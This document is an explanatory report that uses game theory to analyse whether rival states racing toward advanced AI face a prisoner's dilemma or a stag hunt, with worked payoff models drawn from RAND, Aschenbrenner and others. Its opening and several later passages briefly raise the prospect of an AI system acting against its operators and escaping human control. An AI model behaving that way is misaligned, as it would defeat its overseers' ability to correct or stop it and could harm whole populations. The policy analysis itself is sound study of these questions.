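# Which game do rival states play when advanced AI could escape everyone's control?

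## The games, the players and the danger

Governments and companies in several countries are developing AI systems that can do a growing share of skilled work, including the work of improving AI. Many researchers in the field warn of a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot correct or stop it. The concern for relations between states is a loss of control large enough to harm whole countries, perhaps including countries that did not help build the system.

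Suppose that two rival states both take this danger seriously. (The usual example is the United States and China, but the theory applies to any pair.) Each could hold back until the technology is safer, but each has reason to worry that the other will not. Whether they need an agreement, and whether it would hold, depends on how each government ranks the possible outcomes. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, has standard names for the main rankings, and students of international politics have long used them to think about arms races, crises and trade wars. A diplomat who assumes the wrong ranking may spend years negotiating a treaty that neither side needs, or rely on a promise that both sides have good reason to break.

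### Two moves and four outcomes

In the simplest version, states A and B each choose once, at the same moment, without seeing the other's choice. A state can race, which means pressing on with risky development, or pause, which means holding back until development is safer. That gives four outcomes, and the usual letters for a state's payoffs are these:

- R, the reward, when both pause;
- S, the sucker's payoff, when it pauses and the rival races;
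- T, the temptation, when it races and the rival pauses;
- P, the punishment, when both race.

A state's best reply is the move that gives it the best outcome, given what the other does. A move is dominant if it is the best reply to everything the rival might do. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of moves in which neither player would gain by changing only its own move, though the outcome need not be good.

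Two comparisons largely determine which game the states are playing. The best reply to a pause is to pause if R is higher than T, and to race if T is higher. The best reply to a race is to race if P is higher than S, and to pause if S is higher. In the matrices below, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, with 3 for the best outcome and 0 for the worst. The numbers are ranks, except where an example treats them as amounts.

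### The prisoner's dilemma

The Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker named the Prisoner's Dilemma in 1950, according to a Macmillan textbook. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, Oye (1985) describes the game with two suspects. The police hold them for a major crime but can prove only a minor charge. If both stay silent, both receive light sentences. If only one talks, he goes free and his partner receives a very heavy sentence. If both talk, both receive moderate sentences. Each does better by talking, whatever the other does, so both talk and serve longer than if both had stayed silent.

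| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each state ranks the outcomes T, R, P, S, from best to worst. Racing is dominant, and the only equilibrium is for both states to race, although both would prefer that both pause. Talking does not help much, because a state gains by racing whether or not it believes its rival's promise to pause.

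The two states have no authority to enforce a pause. If one existed and fined each state 1.5 points for racing, T would drop to 1.5, below R, and P would drop to −0.5, below S, so pausing would become the dominant move. A weaker authority might fine a state only if it raced while its rival paused. That would lower only T and leave the states in a stag hunt, the game described next. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* gives a domestic parallel in which each citizen would rather let others pay for national defence, and an authoritative state solves the problem by taxing everyone. By contrast, no institution can make and enforce international law, which is the starting point of Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978).

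The conclusion is weaker when the game is repeated. Jervis and Oye both hold that fear of losing future cooperation can sustain restraint when the same two states expect to face the same choice many times, with no known last round. That fear is less able to sustain restraint when the choice can end in disaster the first time.

### The stag hunt

In his *Discourse on Inequality*, Rousseau imagined early people hunting a deer together. Each man knew he had to stay at his post. But if a hare came within one man's reach, he chased it "without scruple" and cared little that his companions lost their prey. Rousseau blamed a lack of foresight, since they gave no thought even to the next day.

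Jervis kept the stag hunt but gave a different reason for its failure. His hunters can think ahead, and they all prefer venison. A hunter leaves his post because he is not sure the others will stay. They might misunderstand the situation, be unable to resist chasing a rabbit, or doubt another member of the party. Voicing the doubt makes matters worse, because it gives a hunter who hears it more reason to leave, which makes the first hunter's suspicion more reasonable.

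| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a stag hunt, each state does best if both pause, but if its rival races, it does better to race too. Mutual pausing and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, and states may end up in either. Other writers call this game a trust dilemma or an assurance game.

Neither state wants to exploit the other, so neither needs the threat of punishment to keep a mutual pause going. But each needs reason to believe that the other will pause. Jervis recommends inspection, which relieves immediate worries and warns of future trouble, and splitting one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a single betrayal does little harm. States, however, find it harder than hunters do to reassure each other. Jervis points to the security dilemma, in which many of the steps a state takes to make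 itself safer make other states less safe. A government that builds up its forces purely out of caution can look to other states as if it is preparing to attack.

A state's choice depends heavily on how bad it would be to pause alone. Jervis argues that a hunter who will starve unless he eats today is likely to chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. This is slightly at odds with Oye's remark that only the order of the payoffs counts in a game played once, which holds when one move is dominant. Neither move is dominant in a stag hunt, so a state has to weigh each payoff by how likely it thinks the rival is to pause, and the sizes of the gaps between payoffs matter. If the numbers in the matrix are amounts rather than ranks, pausing is the better bet when the chance that the rival pauses exceeds one half. If S, the payoff for pausing alone, were lower, the state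 would need more confidence than that.

### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other down the middle of a road. If only one swerves, that driver loses face and the other is a hero, but if neither swerves, they crash. A Stanford University explainer uses the same four values as the matrix below.

| Chicken | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
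| A races | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

The order is T, R, S, P. Each state most wants to race while the other yields, but mutual racing is the worst outcome for both, so the best reply to a determined racer is to yield. MathWorld's *Chicken Game* lists three equilibria. Exactly one player yields in two of them, and both players choose at random in the third. If the numbers above are treated as amounts rather than just ranks, pausing and racing both average 1.5 for a state whose rival pauses half the time, so it has no reason to prefer either move. If both states randomise in this way, they reach the worst outcome, mutual racing, one time in four.

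Although both states fear the crash, mutual pause is not an equilibrium in chicken, because a state that expects its rival to pause does better by racing. The states therefore compete over which of them yields. Jervis describes the tactics: a government tries to convince its adversary that it will stand firm by committing itself publicly, appearing a little irrational, controlling which messages get through, or pretending not to understand the situation. If one side succeeds and the other notices in time, the other backs down, but if both succeed, they crash. Diplomats bargain over which side gives way and what it receives in return. If they want both sides to pause, they need some way to hold each side to it.

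Glenn Snyder brought chicken and the prisoner's dilemma together in "'Prisoner's Dilemma' and 'Chicken' Models in International Politics" (*International Studies Quarterly*, 1971). In *The Deterrence Project*, Zagare (2018) calls the paper seminal and says it began as the first working paper of a conflict research centre that Snyder directed at the University at Buffalo. In *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), Snyder and his colleague Paul Diesing tested several theories and models of crisis on sixteen historical cases.

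### Harmony and deadlock

In the two remaining games diplomacy has little to do, which is one reason why scholars write less about them.

| Harmony | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A races | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

In harmony, each state does best by pausing, whatever its rival does, because R is better than T and S is better than P. Both states therefore pause, even without a treaty, inspections or communication. Oye's example is pure economic liberals, who think open trade is best for a country even if every other country closes its markets.

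Oye's own test for harmony is whether a state would rather pause alone than race alone (S > T). The matrix above fails that test because the lone racer gets 2 and the lone pauser gets 1. By Oye's criterion these states would still need to coordinate, yet each of them pauses unprompted, so the definition by best replies is the better guide to whether an agreement is necessary. The difference matters for AI because a government might well prefer being the only racer to being the only one to pause, and still find racing too dangerous whether or not its rival races.

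Jervis writes that the game turns into chicken if mutual defection becomes so bad that both sides rank it last. That is true of states that begin in a prisoner's dilemma. If they begin in a stag hunt, R is still above T after P falls below S, and the game becomes harmony. A more frightening race can therefore lead to chicken or to mutual restraint, depending on whether a government would still prefer to race if its rival stopped.

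| Deadlock | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

In deadlock, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, as in the prisoner's dilemma. But both states prefer racing together to pausing together, so a treaty offers no mutual gain. Oye also counts a game as deadlock if only one state has that preference, since that state would refuse any deal. Governments could be in deadlock if they thought the danger of losing control was small and the economic and military gains from AI were large. Enforcement and inspection would not help then, and only a change in what the governments believe or want would make an agreement possible.

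Two racing states may be in a prisoner's dilemma, in deadlock, or in a stag hunt that has gone wrong, and an observer cannot tell which from the race alone. Wagner (1983), in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of the conflicts that scholars had used them to explain. Oye heeded this warning and borrowed the advice given to medical students, to think of horses before zebras when they hear hoofbeats. By this advice, an analyst who sees conflict should suspect deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest, and one who sees restraint should suspect harmony before crediting statecraft.

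### The state as a single player

All five matrices treat a state as one player with one ranking of outcomes and full control over its own moves. Oye acknowledges that real governments contain factions and bureaucracies, which can prevent a state from responding to its rival at all. Arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon, even when the cancellation is a response to a move by the other side. Leaders often find it easier to win support at home for a fixed policy than for one that changes with the rival's behaviour. In AI, the companies that build the systems are also players, so a government may decide on a pause and fail to bring it about.

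Jervis notes that even committed leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors, because new people take office and values shift. A rival therefore has to judge both whether the government signing an agreement is sincere and how later governments are likely to behave.

The payoffs reflect how a government values each outcome, not how good that outcome is for its citizens, let alone the world. A government can weigh national prestige and the fortunes of a favoured industry alongside safety. Two governments in deadlock may both be content with a race that endangers everyone else, and the matrix doesn't include payoffs for third countries.

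The valuations may also be inaccurate. According to Jervis, leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. Between the world wars, France saw Germany as a greater threat than Britain did, and just after 1918 it was also more willing than Britain to give up other things for security. The two allies followed different policies towards Germany.

Jervis also reprints part of a 1903 British army memorandum by W. G. Nicholson about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a considerable defensive advantage if it alone built a line, and would be much worse off if only Russia did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. He never mentioned the possibility that neither side would, an omission that Jervis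 thinks strongly biased the analysis. In the notation used here, Nicholson ranked T above P and P above S, and left out R. That ranking is consistent with a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and deadlock, and he would have had to rank R as well to know which of them Britain was in.

Two governments may also rank the outcomes differently. Suppose A ranks them as in a prisoner's dilemma and B as in a stag hunt. A races whatever B does. B would willingly join a mutual pause, but once it understands A's ranking, its best reply is to race too. If B instead ranks the outcomes as in chicken or harmony, it pauses, and A gets its favourite outcome.

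The danger of losing control affects the matrix only through these valuations. A government that fears losing control of its own systems places a lower value on both outcomes in which it races, T and P. If it thinks a rival's runaway system would affect it too, it also places a lower value on S, in which only the rival races, and either P or S may then rank higher.

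## The view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma

People who see the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma can accept that advanced AI is dangerous. They think a government would race even if it were sure its rival would pause, because it would consider the chance to win worth the added risk. They think it would also race if its rival raced, because falling behind would be worse than racing. If they are right, better information about the shared danger will stop the race only by changing how governments value the outcomes.

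### A decisive lead and a fragile treaty

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay on the near future of AI. Its chapter on rivalry between states, *The Free World Must Prevail*, is an early and unusually full statement of the case for this view. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than the smartest people, to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but a coalition with far more advanced weapons won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000.

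He thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI systems greatly speed up AI research. The leader might be able to find and destroy its rival's nuclear submarines and missile launchers, so the rival could no longer rely on deterrence.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a state's ability to get its way in every field of power and to keep that position indefinitely. It calls the technical possibility of such an advantage deeply uncertain, but adds that the threat may worry national security officials more as AI advances. Governments have not consistently behaved as if they believed such an advantage was possible. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach compares the 2024 forecasts with later events and notes that commercial deals and looser export controls differ from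 the security response Aschenbrenner expected.

Aschenbrenner's argument against relying on a treaty starts with the arms control of the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals but kept thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much by cheating. He contrasts this with disarming to very low levels or during rapid technical change, when a secret crash programme could overtake everyone else. He puts AI in this second group, and writes that if a few months' lead is decisive, "the temptation would be too great" for an agreement to last.

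A state would also struggle to know whether its rival was complying. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of the AI risk consultancy Gladstone AI, expects a deadly AI accident to push the American and Chinese presidents into negotiating a halt. But he told Shapira, in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that no existing technology would let the United States verify with confidence that China had stopped.

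Aschenbrenner recommends racing only within limits. He considers a neck-and-neck race the most dangerous way to reach superintelligence, because neither side could risk slowing down at a critical moment. With a lead of about two years, the United States could spend six months of it on safety. Once it was clearly going to win, it could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference in return for safety rules. He never names the game, but he ranks a safe lead as best, a close race as bad and losing as worst, which fits a prisoner's dilemma. He calls a safety treaty fanciful because he doubts it would hold, so he could still think a working treaty would be better than a close race.

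American officials have since made similar claims about the stakes, usually briefly. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) plays a clip of the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, saying that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", and one of the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who wants to keep the American lead. Jake Sullivan, a former national security adviser, is more careful. On PBS he described, as one scenario among several, a world in which the first country to build self-improving AI would be hard to catch and would have an enduring advantage. He said the heads of major American laboratories believe they live in that world.

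Most of these statements are about the danger of losing. They support the claim that P is higher than S, which is also true in a stag hunt, but give little evidence about whether T is higher than R. Aschenbrenner mentions both motives, the incentive to break out and the fear that others will. A rival's credible promise to pause would remove only the fear.

President Trump's remarks are harder to classify. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) quotes him as saying in September 2026, "Whoever wins AI, wins," which suggests a strong temptation to race. In the same week he called the industry's warnings a hoax and said that robots were not going to take over the world. *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026) reports Trump's view that winning would itself help to address the risks. Together, his remarks fit deadlock better than a prisoner's dilemma.

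### Security measured against the rival

A second version of the argument does without a finishing line. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, assume that a state in a geopolitical contest cares about its capability relative to its rival's. They write the security of state i, facing state j, as

U = mᵢ − ψmⱼ

where m is a state's AI capability and ψ (psi), which is greater than zero, measures how much the rival's capability hurts. Work on alignment, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, slows the growth of capability. Each state therefore cuts that work to the lowest workable level, and the world ends up with less of it than would be best for everyone. The authors justify leaving the danger out of the formula on grounds of timing: defeat by a rival is an immediate risk, while misalignment is a prospective one.

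They call the result a prisoner's dilemma, but the formula produces one only if ψ is above 1, meaning that each state minds a gain in its rival's capability more than it values an equal gain in its own. Suppose that a state reaches a capability of 10 if it races and 6 if it pauses. Racing raises its security by 4 whatever the rival does, for any value of ψ. If ψ is 1.5, each state gets −3 when both pause and −5 when both race, so both would prefer a mutual pause and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If ψ is 0.5, each gets 3 when both pause and 5 when both race, so both prefer the race, which is deadlock.

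With a lower ψ, racing looks like a loss only to someone who counts the danger of misalignment, and the formula assumes that the two governments don't. A model has to include that danger in their payoffs to show when governments that do count it would still race.

### The RAND model

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, do this with four quantities. Their report, for the American research organisation RAND, concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thought on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. Two states choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. These correspond to pausing and racing, although the pause here is only a slower and safer path, since exactly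 one of the two states is certain to build AGI whatever they choose. The four quantities are:

- A, the payoff to the state that builds AGI first;
- B, the payoff to the other state, which can still adopt the technology later;
- x, the chance that a state which pauses while its rival races comes first anyway, which lies between 0 and 0.5;
- c, a cost that both states bear if either of them races.

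The term c is the expected harm from loss of control, misuse or war between great powers. If both states make the same move, each has an even chance of being first. So when both pause, each gets A half the time and B half the time, and when both race, each gets the same, minus c. A lone racer gets A with probability 1 − x and B with probability x, minus c. A lone pauser gets A with probability x and B with probability 1 − x, also minus c.

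To see whether a state would race against a rival that pauses, subtract R from T:

T − R = (1 − x)A + xB − c − (0.5A + 0.5B) = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c

The term 0.5 − x is how much racing raises a state's chance of being first, and A − B is how much better it is to be first than second. Their product, (0.5 − x)(A − B), is the expected value of the head start. If it is greater than c, the best reply to a pause is to race, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less than c, the best reply to a pause is to pause, and the game is a stag hunt, which the paper calls a coordination game.

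If A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, the head start is worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, so the switch lies between a shared cost of 1 and a shared cost of 2.

| Outcome for one state | Expected payoff | c = 1 | c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: it races, the rival pauses | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| R: both pause | 0.5A + 0.5B | 6 | 6 |
| P: both race | 0.5A + 0.5B − c | 5 | 4 |
| S: it pauses, the rival races | xA + (1 − x)B − c | 3.4 | 2.4 |

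When c is 1, the payoffs rank T > R > P > S. Both states race and get 5 each, when they could have had 6 each if both had paused. When c is 2, R exceeds T, so mutual pausing becomes an equilibrium. Mutual racing is still an equilibrium too, and pausing is the better choice only if a state thinks its rival is more than 80 per cent likely to pause.

The head start is worth 1.6 in both columns, whether or not the rival races. But racing adds danger only if the rival pauses. If the rival is already racing, the state bears the loss c anyway, and a second racer adds nothing to it. P therefore always exceeds S here, so the model never produces chicken or harmony.

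### Many rounds and one ending

Governments revise their pace of development as results come in, but Abraham and colleagues point out that the race is not an ordinary repeated game because AGI arrives only once. If a state breaks a pause and builds AGI before its rival reacts, it gets the first mover's payoff, and there is no later round in which to punish it.

Their repeated version therefore has an uncertain end. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p and the states play again. With probability 1 − p it arrives, the states receive the payoffs of the one-shot game, and play stops. Until then they also collect interim returns from ordinary progress in AI. Each state gets C per round if both pause and D if both race. If only one races, the racer gets F and the pauser gets E. A state whose situation stays the same throughout can expect a total of

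one-shot payoff + (p / (1 − p)) × interim return per round

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the average number of rounds before the one in which AGI arrives. It is 9 when p is 0.9 and 1 when p is 0.5, so interim returns matter more when AGI is further away.

Suppose first that each state has to pick one move and keep to it until the end. A mutual pause is then an equilibrium if

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

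In the example with c = 1 and p = 0.9, this requires a state to earn about 0.07 more per round when both pause than it would by racing alone. That could happen if rushed systems caused accidents and a public backlash, a possibility discussed elsewhere in the report. But interim returns can also favor racing. In the example with c = 2, which is a stag hunt when played once, a lone racer that earns 0.05 more per round gains 0.45 over nine rounds. That outweighs the 0.4 it loses when AGI arrives, so a mutual pause is no longer an equilibrium.

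Restraint is easier to sustain if the states can react to each other. The authors examine a grim trigger, a strategy in which both states pause until one of them races, after which both race for ever. It sustains a pause if

c + (p / (1 − p)) × (C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D)

If C, D and F are all equal, the interim terms drop out and the condition becomes c > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B). A state that breaks the pause benefits from its head start only if AGI arrives in that same round. Its rival races too in every later round, which removes the head start, but both states still suffer the shared loss whenever AGI arrives. With c = 1, the threat works as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a given round is below 62.5 per cent. If that chance is 10 per cent and interim returns are zero, a state expects 6 from keeping the pause and 5.16 from breaking it. With the same numbers, the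 game is a prisoner's dilemma if it is played only once.

Money can change that result. When AGI is distant, restraint depends mainly on whether C is greater than D, as the paper shows by letting p approach 1. C may not be greater, because fast development can bring in revenue and military applications sooner. In the example just given, suppose racing earns a state 0.1 per round, whether or not its rival also races, while a mutual pause earns nothing. Breaking the pause is then worth 6.06, slightly more than the 6 from keeping it.

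The grim trigger also assumes that each state sees a breach by the next round. Abraham and colleagues stress that punishment can work only if states can detect cheating. With equal interim returns, c = 1 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, a state would benefit from a breach that stayed hidden for ten rounds, since there would be about a 65 per cent chance that AGI arrived before the rival responded. Aschenbrenner worries about this situation because he expects AI systems to speed up AI research so much that a secret programme could win before anyone reacted. Whether the threat of a renewed race can sustain a pause thus depends on how fast AI advances compared with how fast a rival can discover a breach and catch up.

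### How far the dilemma depends on belief

Abraham and colleagues say that the United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma if both judge the benefits of being first to outweigh the risks. Despite their report's title, they do not conclude that the dilemma is inevitable. If both countries came to judge the risks greater, their incentives would favour cooperation, although they would still need ways to verify each other's conduct.

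A modest change in belief about the danger can move governments between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. Suppose a catastrophe would lower each state's payoff by 20 on the scale used above. If governments think racing brings a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, c is 1 and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If they think the chance is 10 per cent, c is 2 and they are in a stag hunt. The model also assumes that both governments hold the same view of the danger, which the paper lists among its limitations. If only one government believes the higher figure, both still race.

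Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends as much on the value of coming first rather than second as on the danger. A country that comes second can copy, buy or adapt what the first has built, and the paper acknowledges that this advantage might even exceed that of being first. If B were 7 instead of 2, with A still at 10, the head start would be worth only 0.6, and a shared cost of 1 would be enough to make the game a stag hunt. If A is as large as Aschenbrenner believes, governments would be tempted to race unless they expected enormous harm. Even then, the dilemma disappears once c exceeds half the gap between A and B, because racing can raise a state's chance of being first by at most one half in this model.

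Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology executive, rejects the claim that China would carry on and win if America alone slowed down, in CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites an estimate by the research group Epoch that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and estimates that the gap would be 13 or 14 months if Chinese laboratories could not learn from American advances. These laboratories train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and also benefit from published ideas and from methods that others have already tested. If American progress slowed, they would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American computing power or on automated AI research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

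These figures rest on extrapolation from computing power and on evidence about distillation that ChinaTalk itself calls scarce, but they cast doubt on the assumption that two states moving at the same pace have equal chances. If racing while its rival paused raised the leader's chance of being first only from 80 to 90 per cent, that gain would be worth 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, which is less than a shared loss of 1. The leader would then prefer to pause as long as its rival did.

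A lead gives a country only limited room to pause alone. In the simulations in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the leading country can pause for 12 months before the follower overtakes it. That pause lowers the probability of global catastrophe from 80 per cent, when both race at full speed, to 29 per cent. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it only slightly more, to 27 per cent. A mutual pause of 24 months lowers it to 7 per cent, but the leader could not pause alone for that long without losing its position. All these figures assume that the first country to arrive cuts short the dangerous period in its rival's development.

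## The view that shared danger makes it a stag hunt

The RAND model treats the prize for coming first and the danger of racing as separate quantities, so a government can believe that the prize is huge and the danger small. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that these beliefs are inconsistent. They assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. These assumptions make racing attractive, but Katzke and Futerman argue that they also imply racing is so dangerous that each state would prefer a mutual pause and would race only if it expected its rival to.

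### Why a larger prize brings a larger danger

To have a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, a state would need to be able to stop it from retaliating. Katzke and Futerman doubt that gradual progress would give a state this ability, because its rivals would either keep up or see the threat coming and interfere. The advantage would have to come from a sudden leap in capability, perhaps because AI systems had begun to improve AI systems. Such a leap would also make a loss of control more likely, because methods that control one generation of systems may fail on a far more capable one, and engineers would have very little time to invent new methods. The consequences would be worse too, since a system that can overwhelm any great power's armed forces can overwhelm those of the state that built it. Racing adds to the danger by diverting effort from research on control.

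On this view, a race would also raise the risk of war. A rival that thought its nuclear deterrent was about to become useless might attack data centres or chip factories while it still could. A rival that did not grasp what superintelligence meant would have no reason to attack, but it would not be racing either. A rival might hold back because it did not know how far the project had got, but a project of that size would be hard to hide. It might also hold back because it expected to win, but that implies a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. Good security against spies does not remove the problem, because a rival that cannot steal the research has more reason to attack.

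*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) restates the case with a similar list of risks. The United States could lose the race, provoke a conflict that might turn nuclear, or see superintelligence escape human control, and the last could be far worse than the other two.

This reasoning links the danger to the prize but does not show which grows faster. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is. If a sudden leap raised that chance from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, a government might still accept the risk in return for lasting military supremacy.

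Their third danger, concentrated power at home, would deter only some governments. The few people in command of a superintelligent system would have a decisive advantage over their own country too, which would make a coup far easier. Citizens of a democracy have good reason to fear that, but a leader who expects to be among those few may see it as a benefit of winning. The race could then be a stag hunt by the citizens' ranking of the outcomes but a prisoner's dilemma by the leader's, and the state would act on the leader's. Public opinion is therefore a limited guide. In a Pew survey of February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent said too slowly, but we cannot tell from these answers how their government ranks the outcomes.

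### A payoff table and a conflicting example

Katzke and Futerman illustrate their conclusion with the payoffs below. Their table matches their text only if the first number in each cell is the column player's payoff. Here the first number is A's payoff, as in the earlier matrices.

| Trust dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Pausing pays 10 instead of 2 if the rival pauses, and 0 instead of 1 if it races. How confident a state must be before it pauses depends on the sizes of these two gaps. Let q be the probability that the rival pauses. By pausing, a state gains R − T if the rival pauses too, and loses P − S if the rival races. The expected gain and loss are equal when

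q = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

This value of q is the critical belief, the lowest probability of a rival's pause at which pausing is the better move. For the payoffs in the table, it is 1 / (8 + 1), or about 11 per cent. Katzke and Futerman do not calculate this figure, but they argue that a state can pause without being certain that its rival will, and conclude that "far from perfect" verification could still support an agreement.

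The payoff of 10 only illustrates a large gap, however, and another example in the same paper favours building over restraint. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it and then either lose control or gain a decisive advantage. The United States considers these two outcomes equally bad, so it builds because the risk is lower. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building below 10 per cent, which means being more than 90 per cent sure of China's restraint.

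The example shows that a state can knowingly endanger humanity for its own security, and that a preference for mutual restraint may not be enough. With these numbers, the United States would welcome a mutual pause but would need very strong evidence that China was keeping to it.

### The threshold between the two games

A model with explicit payoffs can show when a prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt. The philosophy teacher Vaughn Papenhausen builds one in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong that replies to Hunter Ash, a critic of AI safety advocates. Ash points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without using them, and that the threat of retaliation keeps them unused. He argues that if the safety advocates are right, building superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, and a country that had paused could not retaliate once its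 rival had succeeded. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50 per cent.

Papenhausen sets the payoff at zero if neither state builds, and describes the other outcomes with four quantities:

- W, the value of winning the race with a system that stays under control;
- L, the value of losing to a rival whose system stays under control, which is negative;
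- D, the cost to each state if the winner loses control of its system (written here as a positive number);
- p, the probability that the winner loses control.

A lone racer always wins. If both race, each has an even chance. The payoffs are then

R = 0

T = (1 − p)W − pD

P = (1 − p)(W + L)/2 − pD

S = (1 − p)L − pD

The post also assumes that the winner takes from the loser exactly what the loser gives up, so L = −W and P is simply −pD. Against a rival that races, racing is always the better reply (unless p is 1), because it offers an even chance of winning. Against a rival that pauses, a state prefers to pause if T is below zero, which happens when pD is greater than (1 − p)W. Rearranged, the condition is

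p > W / (W + D)

Below this threshold the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above it they are in a stag hunt. The threshold is 10 per cent if doom is nine times as bad as winning is good (D = 9W), and 1 per cent if doom is 99 times as bad. Ash's figure of 50 per cent is correct only for a government that would accept an even gamble between winning and doom.

| Outcome, with W = 1, L = −1 and D = 9 | p = 5% | p = 20% |
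|---|---|---|
| T: it races, the rival pauses | 0.5 | −1 |
| R: both pause | 0 | 0 |
| P: both race | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| S: it pauses, the rival races | −1.4 | −2.6 |

The value of losing, L, does not appear in the threshold because a state that races against a paused rival cannot lose the race, so it weighs only winning and doom. The fear of coming second, which American officials often mention, therefore cannot turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma in this model.

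That result depends on what a mutual pause achieves. Papenhausen assumes that it stops anyone from building superintelligence. In the RAND model, one of the two states still builds AGI after the pause, so the threshold depends partly on the gap between first and second place. A pause of a year or two, after which both states expected to resume the race, would be closer to the RAND case.

The assumption that L = −W affects the result only when the danger is small. Papenhausen notes that if losing is less bad than winning is good, the game becomes deadlock at very low values of p. With L = −0.5W and D = 9W, for example, both states would prefer a mutual race to a mutual pause if p were below about 2.7 per cent. The model also assumes that the first superintelligence settles the contest permanently, so the loser's system never causes doom. Without that assumption, the game can become harmony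 when p is high.

### How leaders compare winning with doom

Papenhausen regards D = 9W as a conservative assumption, because doom means that humans lose all control of the future and probably die out. The post also cites the heads of AI companies on the probability of doom. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put it at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it is not zero. Amodei's and Musk's figures would put the states at or above the threshold.

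A reader replying to the post questions the ratio instead of the probability. The winner might get to use the resources of a large part of the universe, in which case W could be as large as D. The reader doubts that leaders think in such terms, but suggests they might have a more personal motive, since superintelligence might let them live more or less forever instead of dying of old age. Papenhausen answers that most government leaders don't consider life extension, although heads of laboratories might. The reader expects governments to start considering it at about the time they start to take extinction seriously, since both ideas follow from taking superintelligence seriously.

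Neither of them has direct evidence of how leaders weigh these outcomes, and the threshold is sensitive to those weights. It rises from 10 per cent to 33 per cent if doom is only twice as bad as winning is good. A government's estimate of p matters just as much. A president who considers the warnings a hoax, as Trump has said he does, presumably puts p close to zero, and then no plausible ratio of D to W would make the race a stag hunt for him.

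### How much assurance a state needs

Papenhausen writes that once the states are in a stag hunt, the hard part is verification and assurance. Papenhausen does not say how much assurance would be enough, but the post's payoffs imply an answer. The calculations that follow are new to this report.

Because each state has an even chance when both race, P lies halfway between T and S, and the formula for the critical belief shortens to (P − S) / (R − P). If L = −W, this becomes

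q = (1 − p)W / (pD)

With p = 20 per cent and D = 9W, the critical belief is 0.8 / 1.8, or about 44 per cent. Suppose losing is three times as bad as winning is good, so L = −3W. P then falls to −2.6W and S to −4.2W, and the critical belief rises to 1.6 / 2.6, or about 62 per cent. The game is still a stag hunt, but a state that is 50 per cent sure its rival will pause would pause in the first case and race in the second.

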